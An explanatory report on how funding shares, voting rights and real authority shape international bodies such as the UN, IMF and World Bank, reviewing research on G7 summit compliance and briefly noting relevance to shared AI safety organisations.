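# Funding and Control of Shared International Bodies, and What They Mean for AI Safety

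## What does it mean to fund, control and comply with an international body?

International bodies are organisations that several states set up to do shared work, such as lending money, setting aviation standards or inspecting nuclear sites. In most of them, the member states meet in a governing organ, and a permanent staff (the secretariat) does the daily work under a head chosen by the members. The members supply most of the money and decide what the body does, but a state's share of the funding does not always match its share of the votes. For example, a rich state may pay a quarter of the budget and cast one vote in a hundred.

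A member that pays a large part of an international body's budget but has few votes may or may not get what it wants from the people who run the body. The secretariat needs the money, so it has reason to keep a large payer content. But the other members can outvote that payer every time, and John Kirton, a political scientist who studies the G7 summits of rich democracies, suggested in 2006 that money without managerial control may bring "unresponsiveness and frustrations". The same question arises for organisations in which several governments or AI companies jointly support research, testing or rules for advanced AI, since someone has to decide who pays for them and who directs them.

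### Assessed, core and earmarked money

United Nations organisations report their income in common categories that also work well for other bodies. One of these is the assessed contribution, a payment a state must make as a member. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Data Standards for UN System Wide reporting of financial data* (2023), the rulebook for these reports, defines it as a fixed amount, calculated from an agreed formula, that states undertake to pay when they sign a treaty.

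Voluntary payments are either core or earmarked contributions, according to the glossary of the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024). The donor of a core contribution requires no specific use, so the body may spend it as its governing organs decide. The donor of an earmarked contribution specifies the use, such as a theme, country or project, and generally receives a separate report on the money.

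Earmarked money is now the largest of the three types of funding. Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* puts the UN system's 2024 income at $68.3 billion, including $41.4 billion (about 61%) in earmarked contributions and $5.3 billion (about 8%) in unearmarked voluntary ones. The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) puts assessed payments at roughly 27% of income.

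Earmarks differ in how much they restrict the use of the money. Some donors pay into a pooled fund for several UN agencies, and a committee under UN leadership picks the projects. Others pay into a thematic fund, where a single agency decides how to divide the money within a broad goal. Under the strictest earmarks, the donor chooses the specific project. All of these count as "earmarked" in the statistics, although donors of thematic grants give up most of the detailed choices that donors of project grants keep.

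"Core" also has more than one meaning. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies that collects aid statistics, counts assessed payments as core because the donor attaches no conditions to them. A narrower definition includes only voluntary payments without conditions. The two definitions give figures different enough to mislead. The United Nations (2025) reported that core money made up 18.8% of all contributions to its development work in 2023, but only 12.7% of voluntary contributions. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of control, because a state that dislikes a body's work can stop a voluntary core payment but must still pay its assessed contribution.

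### Rights to decide and rights to block

Control rights are powers to decide what a body does. The main ones let their holders do rather different things.

| Control right | What its holder can decide | What its holder can block |
|---|---|---|
| One equal vote in the assembly of members | A small part of every decision on policy, money and elections | Almost nothing alone, under majority rule |
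| A weighted vote, usually in line with financial stake | A larger part of the same decisions | Any decision that needs a special majority, if the holder's share is big enough |
| A seat on the executive board | Part of the decisions between assemblies, such as programmes and loans | Little alone, though a board member sees proposals early and can argue for changes |
| A veto | Nothing by itself | Every decision that the veto covers |
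| Approval of the budget | How much the body may spend, and on what | New work that needs new money |
| Appointment of the head | Who runs the secretariat and, through that person, much of the senior staff | Candidates, and sometimes a second term |

A funder might want to stop a body from publishing some reports and to make its staff write others, but a veto only allows the first.

The formal rules may also be a poor guide to how members reach a decision. All 193 UN member states negotiate and decide budget matters in the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, according to *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Each state has one vote. Yet the Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Voting records therefore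 cannot show which states, if any, gave way to others in negotiating that budget.

A vote in a governing body also gives a state influence only over the money that the body controls. Graham (2024) pointed out in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* that the UN's multilateral governing bodies do not directly control earmarked funds, so a donor can steer its own contribution without winning a vote. She concluded that equal voting rights do not automatically give poorer states influence, and that rich states which earmark most of their money are in a weak position to complain that they have no influence.

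### Formal and real authority

Even where a right to decide applies, its holder may not be the one who really decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They used information to explain why one party can have formal authority while another has real authority.

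In their model, a superior (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") must choose one project or none. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, which takes effort. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each person has a favourite project, and at least one project is so bad that neither would pick at random.

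If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite and the subordinate's opinion makes no difference. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. She could refuse, but she would then have to do nothing or guess, and his proposal will probably do her some good. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of her own investigation,

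where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. A high *α* means that the two want similar things.

As an invented example, let *E* be 0.2, *e* be 0.6, *α* be 0.5 and *B* be 100. The superior is informed and chooses for herself in 20% of cases. In another 48% (0.8 × 0.6) she approves the subordinate's proposal, and in the remaining 32% nothing happens. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of investigation, is (0.2 × 100) + (0.48 × 0.5 × 100) = 44. Although she always has formal authority, he has real authority more than twice as often as she does.

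A finance ministry could easily be in her position. Its delegates may have the votes to amend a long budget that the secretariat drafted, but too little time or knowledge to see which lines to change. Aghion and Tirole listed "supranational authority/country" among their examples of a hierarchy, with the authority on top. Treating member states as the superior and the secretariat as the subordinate reverses that example, though it is a standard approach in research on international organisations.

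The obvious remedy is for the superior to investigate more, but in the model a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. He may also withhold information if their aims differ widely, because a better-informed superior is more likely to reject the project he favours. Strong control rights can therefore leave a funder with fewer proposals and poorer information, which matters for any body whose usefulness depends on what its staff find out.

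International bodies have many superiors, which weakens each superior in two ways. When several superiors want the same thing and share the benefit, each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole found that this usually raises the subordinate's real authority, but not always, because with some cost structures more monitors improve monitoring. When the superiors want different things, one may veto a proposal, or the subordinate may be able to play them off against one another. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, applied similar reasoning to donors. Core funders pool their money and must exercise their control rights collectively, which dilutes each funder's influence, while an earmark gives a single donor its own contract.

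In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the subordinate does not respond to pay. They then added a bonus, which he receives when the project turns out well for the superior. A modest bonus increases his real authority because he works harder on proposals and she checks them less. He recommends the project she wants only if the bonus outweighs his private reasons for preferring another. This version of the model is the closest the theory comes to a funder that pays but does not control. The fit is loose because a state owes its assessed contribution whether or not it is pleased with the results.

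A funder can also have real authority that no voting rule gives it. The Global Observatory recounts that from the 1980s Western states, by then outnumbered in the UN General Assembly, adopted a policy of zero growth for assessed budgets, partly to counter the new majority's influence. Late payment is a less precise way to apply pressure. The United Nations reported that the United States owed it $1.5 billion in dues at 30 September 2025, and that it had by then borrowed all of the Working Capital Fund it keeps for such shortages. These figures show that non-payment harms the organisation, but a cash shortage alone is not evidence that a secretariat will do what the non-payer asks.

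### The contribution-control gap

The contribution-control gap is a funder's share of a body's budget minus its share of the votes, in percentage points. Suppose a body has 100 members with one vote each. A member that pays 25% of the budget has 1% of the votes, so its gap is 24 points. If the body instead gave out votes in proportion to payment, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank roughly do, the same member would have 25% of the votes and a gap of zero.

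The gap can be negative. If the other 99 members share the remaining 75% of the budget equally, each pays about 0.76% and has 1% of the votes, a gap of about −0.24 points. Their gaps add up to −24 points, which cancels the large payer's +24. Members' gaps always sum to zero when members supply the whole budget. A foundation or company that gives money but has no vote has a gap equal to its share of the budget.

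The size of the gap depends heavily on which budget is used. Suppose the member in the example pays $25 million towards an assessed budget of $100 million, and the body also receives $300 million in earmarked grants from others. The gap is still 24 points when measured against the assessed budget, but against total income the member's share is only 6.25% and the gap is 5.25 points. Both figures are correct, but the first concerns the spending on which members vote, while the second concerns how much the body depends on that member for its income.

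The measure also misses much of what gives a funder influence. A member's power depends on the majority required as well as on its share of the votes. A member with 25% of the votes can block any decision that requires an 80% majority, but it cannot block a decision alone under simple majority rule, and the gap is zero in both cases. The measure also leaves out separate vetoes, and the influence that a state may gain when its nationals hold senior posts in the secretariat or when it lends the body its experts.

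Threats to leave are also missing, and their effect depends on whether others would replace the lost money. In 2024 the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom supplied about half of what the main donor countries gave to multilateral development bodies, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*. If any one of them left, its contribution would be hard to replace. A threat from a state that pays 2% has much less effect, whatever its gap.

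So a large gap is a reason to ask whether a funder lacks control. It does not answer the question.

### Three relations under one word

"Compliance" causes more confusion than either funding or control, because writers use it for at least three relations between different parties.

Compliance can mean that a body's secretariat does what a paying member asks, which is better called "responsiveness". This differs from good performance, since a body may follow a donor's wishes closely and be worse run as a result. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya studied 64 assessments of 32 organisations and found that a larger share of earmarked money was associated with weaker planning and management, though not with worse results in the field.

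Another is between a state and its own promises. Researchers on the G7 usually use "compliance" to mean that a government did what it said it would do, perhaps with an international body's help. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, described a method that scores a commitment 1 if the government fulfils it completely and −1 if the outcome is the opposite of what it promised. They argued that governments did better where finance ministries had strong links to powerful multilateral organisations. Those organisations are a possible cause of compliance in this argument, but the score measures only the government's compliance.

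The last relation, compliance, is between a rule and the firms it covers. A firm complies when it does what the rule requires. For example, an AI developer complies with a standard by running the safety test it prescribes before releasing a model. The firm is usually not a member of the body that wrote the standard, and it may not have promised anyone that it would comply.

One of these relations can succeed while the others fail. A government may persuade a development bank to open a debt-relief fund and then not pay the share it promised, so the bank was responsive but the government did not comply. Another government may keep its promise because its parliament wanted the policy regardless of any international body. A secretariat may write exactly the standard its members requested, and firms may ignore it. If firms do follow the standard, they may be doing so because a national law requires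 the same thing.

A funder's control over a body can even reduce compliance. If a firm funds its own inspector, and the inspector is very responsive to the firm, the inspector may overlook faults, which gives the firm less reason to comply with the rules. Inferring how firms behave from who controls a body therefore requires evidence that control changed what the body did, and that what the body did changed what the firms did.

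## Why did early studies of G7 promises credit control of the IMF and World Bank?

Some researchers who study the G7 think its members keep promises better when they control the international body that has to carry them out. The G7 has no charter, secretariat or formal way to punish a member that breaks a promise. Its leaders also often promise things that they need other organisations to do, such as reducing poor countries' debts. In the 1990s Ella Kokotsis, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, found that the United States and Canada had kept their promises on debt and on aid to Russia much better than those on the environment. She and the economist Joseph Daniels attributed this partly to the G7's power in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development.

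### How researchers score a summit promise

Leaders publish a joint statement, the communiqué, at the end of each summit, and researchers search it for promises. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, who were the first to do this systematically, treated the economic communiqué as something close to a contract and ignored other statements. They kept only promises concrete enough to measure, whether to adopt a policy measure, such as a balanced-budget law, or to achieve an outcome, such as lower inflation. They scored each promise from −1 (the opposite happened) to +1 (complete fulfilment), with fractions allowed.

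Kokotsis scored compliance using only three values, as described in *Explaining G8 Effectiveness* (Kokotsis 2004). A score of +1 means full or nearly full compliance, and −1 means complete or nearly complete failure. A score of 0 means either that the government has started but not finished, or that something outside the executive branch stood in its way.

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based in Toronto, has published annual reports on this pattern since 1996. It scores only some promises. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) uses public documents and news reports to assess 20 of the 148 promises from that year's summit in Canada.

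The averages are easy to misread because there are two ways of turning them into percentages. Older papers multiply the score by 100, so +0.43 becomes 43%. Recent reports put −1 at 0%, 0 at 50% and +1 at 100%, which amounts to

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

The average score for the 2025 summit was +0.61. The formula converts this to 80.5%, which van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report as 80%. An older paper would have reported it as 61%. Comparing this 80% with the 43% from an older paper would therefore suggest that compliance had almost doubled, although the underlying scores are +0.61 and +0.43.

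Neither percentage is the share of promises that governments kept. For example, Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis* credits leaders with following through on 92% of the priority promises from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, but that figure is a converted score of +0.83. If every individual score had been +1 or 0, members would have complied fully in 83% of cases and partly in the rest.

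Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, noted that Kokotsis scored governments more strictly than her predecessors did, because she gave −1 to a government that did nothing. Von Furstenberg and Daniels gave −1 only when the outcome was the opposite of what the government had promised.

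### The first scores, 1975 to 1989

In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975-1989* (1992), von Furstenberg and Daniels scored 209 promises from the first fifteen summits and found an average score of about 0.31. This means that, on average, governments had moved only about a third of the way toward what they promised.

The averages for single issues varied widely, from 0.73 for trade and 0.66 for energy down to −0.70 for exchange rates. However, according to the table in Kokotsis and Daniels, the trade figure averages seven scores and the exchange-rate figure two. If the summits had no ambition and no effect, an average of seven scores would typically differ from zero by about 0.41 by chance, and the trade figure is less than twice that. The overall average is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is more than four times the typical chance variation for a sample of its size.

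These scores are limited evidence, but they do not support the idea that control helps. Exchange rates scored lowest, even though they are close to the work of the IMF, where the G7 is powerful. Trade scored highest, and Kokotsis and Daniels later wrote that the G7 has no disproportionate voting rights in the World Trade Organization. Governments did no better on policy measures under their direct control (0.28) than on everything else (0.31), though the first group contained only ten scores.

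Most of the 209 promises concerned inflation, budgets and other domestic matters, so they could provide little evidence about control of an international body. Kokotsis chose issues better suited to the question.

### Kokotsis's study of the United States and Canada

Kokotsis examined 83 promises from the 1988 to 1995 summits. She compared the United States, the G7's most powerful member, with Canada, its least powerful, on four issues.

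| Issue | Promises | Average score | Older percentage | Newer percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Russia | 21 | +0.81 | 81% | 90.5% |
| Poor countries' debt | 13 | +0.73 | 73% | 86.5% |
| Climate change | 34 | +0.34 | 34% | 67% |
| Biodiversity | 15 | −0.13 | −13% | 43.5% |
| All four | 83 | +0.43 | 43% | 71.5% |

Each promise received two scores, one for each country. On climate, for example, the 34 promises received 68 scores, which added up to +23 according to Kokotsis (2006) in *Explaining Compliance with G7/8 Sustainable Development Commitments, 1975-2005*. Dividing 23 by 68 gives the 34% in the table. Canada scored 50% on climate and the United States 18%, both on the older scale.

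Kokotsis and Daniels explained why compliance differed between issues by starting with who handles a promise inside each government. A summit promise on debt or on Russia goes to the finance ministry (the Treasury in Washington), which has long-standing links with the IMF, the World Bank and the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments. These organisations are responsible for carrying out debt relief and aid to Russia. As their major shareholders, G7 members can set the agenda, prompt action and secure agreement. The organisations then act on what the leaders promised, which makes compliance more likely.

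A promise on climate or biodiversity goes instead to an environment department, and from there to scattered UN specialised agencies in which each state has one vote. The G7 lacks what Kokotsis and Daniels called "overwhelming controlling strength" in these agencies, so its leaders cannot count on them to act. Kokotsis and Daniels therefore expected lower compliance, especially for promises that need an international organisation to act.

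They also turned the explanation into advice for leaders. Using Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, they recommended that leaders make promises for an international organisation to fulfil only if the G7 has a high degree of real authority over it. They gave the IMF as an example of a suitable body and the World Trade Organization as an example of an unsuitable one.

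Kokotsis's scores cover only the last step of this argument, how well the G7 members themselves complied. They don't separately measure what the IMF or World Bank did because G7 members asked for it.

The argument also leaves the roles of money and votes unclear. A member with a large stake in the IMF or World Bank contributes a lot of money and has many votes. For the UN agencies, Kokotsis and Daniels blamed the voting rule, but they also mentioned the G7's "capabilities and contributions" in the field. In her 2004 paper, Kokotsis counted money as one way of gaining control, alongside military contributions and political capital. A large payer without votes should have some control over the body if paying is enough to give it, but may have very little if control comes from votes. We cannot tell which is true from her four issues, because in none of them did the G7 clearly pay most of the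 bill while others held the votes.

### Debt promises after 1998

The 2004 paper's main evidence for control was debt relief. Kokotsis cited 86% compliance with debt relief promises after the 1999 Cologne summit and 100% after the 2001 Genoa summit, both on the older scale. She attributed these results to the IMF, the World Bank and the Paris Club, which G7 members "effectively control".

The appendix to the same paper includes weaker years. *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments* (Kirton 2006) and the report on the 2025 summit add two more.

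| Summit | Debt score | Stage of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1998 | 0 | Final |
| Cologne, 1999 | +0.86 | Final |
| Genoa, 2001 | +1.00 | Final |
| Kananaskis, 2002 | −0.50 | Interim, after about six months |
| Kananaskis, 2002 | +0.25 | Final |
| Evian, 2003 | 0 | Interim |
| Gleneagles, 2005 | 0 | Interim |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | +0.13 | Final |

Interim scores tend to be lower than final ones because governments have had less time to act, so the final scores are the fairer comparison. The final score for 2002 is doubtful, though, because a note elsewhere in Kokotsis's appendices lists debt among the issues left out of that year's final assessment. Even so, the fall in scores after Genoa is hard to attribute to a loss of control, because the G7 members were still major shareholders of the IMF and World Bank in 2002. Six months after that year's summit, no member had complied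 fully with the debt promise, and the United States, the largest shareholder of both institutions, scored −1.

The promises changed from one summit to the next. A promise that the IMF will adopt new rules for debt relief may need little more than votes on its board, whereas a promise to pay for that relief may need money from national parliaments. Control of the IMF helps much more with the first kind of promise. This could explain why scores fell while voting power stayed the same, but it also means that control is at most one of several things a government needs to keep its promises.

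Promises to reform the international financial institutions should support the theory even more strongly, since they concern the bodies that the G7 is supposed to control. Kokotsis listed a score of +0.29 for one such promise in 1996–97 and −1.00, the lowest possible, for another. The −1.00 appears to be from 2001–02, when debt relief scored +1.00.

### Rival explanations

Besides voting power, Kokotsis and Daniels gave a large role to finance ministries, which are old, well funded and used to carrying out international agreements. Environment departments were newer, had less money and had no settled procedure for following up a summit. Officials in Ottawa and Washington confirmed to the researchers that finance ministries had the best-developed follow-through. A capable finance ministry might therefore have kept promises on debt whatever the IMF's voting rules were.

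Regular meetings are another possible cause. G7 finance ministers and their deputies had met since 1986, and by the late 1990s the ministers were meeting four times a year on G7 business. G7 environment ministers began meeting only in 1992. Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat, told the researchers that meetings soon after a summit did the most for compliance, and he singled out the IMF meetings that finance ministers attend about three months later. In his account, the IMF helps by bringing ministers together at a useful time, which it would do under any voting rule.

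All these causes would produce the same pattern in Kokotsis's data. Debt and aid to Russia had weighted votes, strong ministries and regular meetings, while climate and biodiversity lacked all three for at least part of the period. Although there were 83 promises, the comparison is between two pairs of issues, so it cannot show which difference mattered. Kirton made a related criticism in 2006, noting that Kokotsis's model came from only two countries and four issues.

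Climate and biodiversity both depended on UN agencies where countries had equal votes, yet their scores were 47 points apart on the older scale, more than the 39 points between debt and climate. Kirton and Cormier reported that the only negative score for any country on any issue was that of the United States on biodiversity, so the lowest figure in the study is due in large part to one government's record on one issue.

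Compliance did not rise with a country's voting share either. Canada has a much smaller share of the votes at the IMF than the United States, but its overall compliance score was 53%, against 34% for the United States. Kokotsis and Daniels attributed this to the permanent summit office in Canada's foreign ministry. Washington had no such office, and one US official told them that the energy "falls off dramatically post-summit". This comparison does not refute the shareholder argument, which concerns the G7's collective power, but the reason for the difference again lies inside the governments.

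The timing of environmental compliance is stronger evidence against the control explanation. Kokotsis and Daniels found no net compliance on climate or biodiversity from 1989 to 1991, then a high level from 1992. They credited the rise to the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and the start of regular meetings of G7 environment ministers, both in 1992. The Earth Summit opened new conventions on both subjects for signature three weeks before that year's G7 summit. G7 members did not gain weighted votes in the UN agencies that year.

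Later scoring of all G7 members makes the date of the rise less certain. In Kirton and Cormier's figures, climate compliance was −0.10 for 1989 but already +0.43 for 1990, then peaked at +0.71 in 1992 and fell to +0.29 in 1995. Kirton and Cormier also mention the change of US president from George H. W. Bush to Bill Clinton as a possible cause. None of these possible causes involves votes in an international body.

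Other results from the same researchers do not fit the expected ranking. In *Keeping Sustainable Development Commitments*, a study of the 1992 to 1994 summits, Kokotsis concluded that governments had kept their environmental promises more fully than their development ones. Her 2004 paper gave average scores of 72% for political and security promises and 34% for economic ones between 1996 and 2002, both on the older scale. The political group covered terrorism, arms control and landmines, which the IMF and World Bank do not handle. Kokotsis credited strong foreign ministries for that result.

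Voting power at the IMF and World Bank may still have helped with the promises on debt and Russia, and it plausibly explains why those organisations acted quickly once the G7 had agreed. But strong ministries and frequent meetings can explain most of the same scores, as well as the improvement on the environment, which voting power cannot explain.

### Were the promises easy to keep?

Governments may comply with their promises mainly because the promises were easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, raised this objection to research on treaties, in which several scholars had found that states generally comply even without much enforcement. They imagined a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether fewer rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She hears very few mistakes and concludes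 that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

States likewise choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to know an agreement's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each start with a 100% tariff. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and in the model even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

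The G7 has no formal punishments, so this reasoning suggests that the promises its members keep are mostly shallow. It also suggests another explanation for the high compliance scores on debt. Finance ministers who sit on the governing bodies of the IMF and World Bank may know before a summit what those bodies are about to approve, and can have their leaders promise that. Compliance would then be high even if the ministers' control of these institutions changed nothing after the summit. Leaders who followed the advice to make promises only where they have real authority would strengthen this pattern.

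The 2025 scores show how much a promise's wording can matter. All eight members, including the European Union, received +1 for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", a promise that almost any conservation programme would satisfy. The promise to support countries facing debt problems averaged only +0.13. This reverses Kokotsis's ranking, but it does not mean that G7 members now have more control over biodiversity bodies than over the IMF.

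Summit scholars do have some evidence that the promises were ambitious. In a 1993 study, von Furstenberg and Daniels compared the economic promises with OECD forecasts made close to the time of each summit. The forecasts provided what Downs and colleagues asked for, an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Promises that only matched the forecasts would have shown no ambition. Von Furstenberg and Daniels statistically rejected the combined hypothesis that the summits had neither ambition nor effect. Kokotsis and Daniels took this to mean that the promises were ambitious and that governments had partly kept them.

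This is a reasonable answer for the economic promises of 1975 to 1989, and the average score of 0.31 also suggests that many were not easy to keep. The answer is less conclusive than it sounds, because rejecting a combined hypothesis shows that at least one part is wrong, but not which one.

More recent evidence on energy is consistent with this. Kokotsis, in *G7 France*, reported 86% compliance with ambitious, highly binding promises and 81% with less binding ones, apparently on the newer scale. However, firm wording does not prove that a promise was difficult, since a government can firmly commit to something it already planned to do. In the same data, promises referring to outside agencies or institutions had only 78% compliance.

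Kokotsis and Daniels described the promises on debt, Russia, climate and biodiversity as "specific and often ambitious" but did not report a comparison with forecasts. Without an estimate of what the United States and Canada would have done anyway, we can't rule out that some of the gap between 73% on debt and −13% on biodiversity reflects how much each promise required of them.

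## Has the claim that money without control fails been tested?

John Kirton suggested in 2006 that international bodies may be unresponsive to members that pay a lot but control little. He did not test this, and neither did the later studies of G7 promises discussed below. Those studies mostly compared promises that mention an international organisation with promises that do not. None recorded how much of each organisation's budget the G7 supplied or how many of its votes the G7 held.

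The suggestion comes from Kirton (2006), in *Implementing G8 Economic Commitments*, a paper for a seminar in Moscow shortly before Russia hosted that year's summit. (The G7 was called the G8 while Russia took part.) Kirton listed ten hypotheses about when international organisations help G8 members keep their promises. The fifth, on managerial control, is that an organisation helps more when G8 members and their partners dominate its management through voting shares, decision rules and seats on its executive board.

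In a footnote to this hypothesis, Kirton wrote that financial contributions may not have the same effect as managerial control. His only example was UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and its relations with the United States and the United Kingdom. He did not give either country's share of the budget or the votes.

Kokotsis had treated money as one way to gain control of an organisation, so by her account a large payer should normally gain some. Kirton's footnote allows for a member that keeps paying without ever gaining control.

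The payers also differ, since the hypothesis is about G8 members dominating a body together and the footnote is about two individual countries. The United States could belong to an organisation's dominant group and still lose an argument with the rest of that group. Any test therefore has to specify whose money and whose votes it measures.

### Three views of the G8 and other organisations

Kirton placed the hypothesis within a wider disagreement about whether the G8 needs other organisations. Kokotsis thought the G8 governs through them if its members control them.

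Kirton had earlier argued the opposite, that the G8 governs against the older organisations. In his account, it does so because its founders disliked those organisations and created the summit after the organisations had failed in the crises of the early 1970s. The G8 first tried to reinforce them, then to reform them, and finally to replace them with bodies of its own, such as the G20 group of finance ministers. On this view, the older organisations have outdated mandates and a record of failure, and leaders should not expect much help from them.

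Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat, held a view between these two, that the G8 mostly governs without other organisations. His main example was the OECD, which covered all the summit's economic subjects and included all the summit countries. Its relations with the G8 were still often tense or distant, because the leaders disliked bureaucratic procedures. In Kirton's summary of Bayne's view, the G8 and other organisations ignore each other when their agendas differ and clash when their agendas are the same.

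One of Kirton's examples fits poorly with his own hypothesis about control. The 1995 summit in Halifax, Canada, focused on reforming international institutions, including the IMF and the World Bank. Kirton called the result a "great failure" and described the organisations as impervious to change by a determined G7. Yet the G7 is supposed to dominate the boards of both the IMF and the World Bank. If he was right about Halifax, voting power was not enough to get major reform from them, though it may still have helped with smaller requests.

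Kirton concluded that no existing analysis gave a compelling reason to prefer any of the three views.

### What Kirton measured

Kirton called his evidence an initial assessment, and he tested only the first two of his ten hypotheses. These were that members comply better when heads of international organisations take part in the summit, and that they comply better when the promises refer to such organisations.

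The evidence on participation is weak. From 1996 to 2005, average compliance was 50.3% for the five summits where heads of organisations met the leaders and 43.6% for the other five, both on the older scale. Scores vary so much from year to year that two groups of five summits would typically differ by about 13 points by chance alone, roughly twice the difference Kirton found. Including the summits back to 1989 shrinks the difference to one point. The best-kept promises from 1996 to 2005 came from the 2000 summit in Okinawa, Japan, which no organisation attended.

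Kirton also listed the G8's share of the membership of the OECD and the UN for every year from 1975 to 2005, but he did not analyse these figures. They could not have explained much of the variation in compliance, because the G8's share of UN members stayed between 3.8% and 4.7% while compliance ranged from −48% to +100%. He did not compile similar figures for budgets or votes.

For the second hypothesis, Kirton looked at three summits. He divided each summit's promises into a better-kept and a worse-kept group, then counted how often each group mentioned international organisations. This method gives extra weight to a promise that names the same organisation several times. The table uses Kirton's scores to make a simpler comparison, between the average score of promises that name any organisation and that of promises that name none. The number of promises is in brackets.

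| Summit | Promises naming an organisation | Promises naming none |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, 2000 | +0.86 (6) | +0.75 (5) |
| Sea Island, 2004 | +0.15 (3) | +0.63 (15) |
| Gleneagles, 2005 | +0.65 (12) | +0.67 (9) |
| All three | +0.63 (21) | +0.66 (29) |

Across the 50 promises, naming an organisation made almost no difference. This fits Bayne's view better than the other two, but a mention in a communiqué is a poor measure of how much an organisation was involved.

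#### Gleneagles, 2005

The 2005 summit in Gleneagles, Scotland, provided the best evidence for the control hypothesis. Kirton had nearly final scores for 21 of its 212 promises. The ten best-kept promises mentioned international organisations 11 times, and the other eleven mentioned them 8 times.

Four bodies appeared only in the better-kept group, and Kirton singled out three of them: the Quartet (the UN, the United States, the European Union and Russia, working together on Middle East peace), the Paris Club of creditor governments, and the African Development Bank. He said the G7 dominated the membership and management of all three. He added that it also dominated the African Development Bank's funding, so the effects of control and money cannot be separated in that case. The fourth body, the IMF, appeared in the same promise as the African Development Bank.

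But each of these bodies appeared in only one promise, and the other mentions do not fit the pattern. The World Bank, which the G7 is supposed to control, appeared once in the better-kept group and twice in the worse-kept group. The UN appeared three times in each group. Four of the ten best-kept promises named no organisation. UNESCO appeared once, alongside a World Bank programme, in a promise on education in Africa that scored +0.67, about average for the summit.

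Promises on debt relief again scored well. The promise on African debt, which had scored 0 at the interim stage, reached +1.00, and a promise on Iraq's debt reached +0.75. Together with a debt promise from the 2004 summit, these are the only promises from the three summits that named just lenders or creditor groups dominated by the G7, and the three averaged +0.92. But all three concerned debt, so, as with Kokotsis's results, strong finance ministries could explain the scores as well as voting power could.

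#### Sea Island, 2004

At the 2004 summit in Sea Island, in the United States, promises were kept less well when they named organisations. Kirton thought the choice of organisations might be the reason, since the worst-kept promises relied heavily on the UN, to which nearly every country belongs. He also noted that these promises gave the organisations instructions instead of offering them support, and that the hosts had invited no organisations to the summit.

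This explanation is based on two promises. The promise on terrorist financing mentioned UN bodies three times and scored +0.44. The promise on financing development scored −1.00, the worst result of the summit, but it named the World Bank as well as the UN. The G7 is supposed to control the World Bank, so this result counts against the hypothesis at least as much as for it.

#### Okinawa, 2000

The Okinawa results are the hardest to reconcile with the control hypothesis. The five best-kept promises mentioned the UN four times, the World Trade Organization (WTO) four times and the World Health Organization (WHO) once. The G7 does not dominate voting in any of these bodies. All four WTO mentions came from one trade promise, which scored +1.00, even though Kokotsis and Daniels had cited the WTO as an example of a body leaders should not rely on. The promises that named these organisations also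 gave them instructions, which Kirton had treated as a possible weakness at Sea Island.

Kirton suggested that the host might matter, since Japan was committed to the UN and the United States under George W. Bush was sceptical of it. He also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which came between the two summits. Either could explain the difference, but comparing two summits that differed in host, promises and world events cannot show which does.

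### Does the wording of a promise matter more?

Leaders can also try to improve compliance through the way they write a promise. In his paper of March 2006, Kirton used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of each of several factors while holding the others constant, on 42 finance and development promises from 1996 to 2004. He checked each promise for eight features:

- a prominent place in the summit documents (priority placement)
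- a specific target
- a timetable
- a requirement to report back at the next summit
- money mobilised
- a named agent to carry it out
- a role for a G8 body
- a role for another international institution.

Only a timetable and priority placement appeared to help. A timetable raised the score by 0.42 points in one version of the analysis and 0.64 in another. The estimates for priority placement differ more, from 8% to 0.51 points. For the 0.64 and 0.51 estimates, Kirton first subtracted the summit's average score from each promise's score, to remove whatever had affected all of that year's promises.

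Naming an international institution in a promise had no detectable effect. In Kirton's data, the nine promises that named one averaged +0.25 and the other 33 averaged +0.33. Because the analysis grouped all the institutions together, including some UN bodies with equal votes, it could not have shown an effect of control even if there was one.

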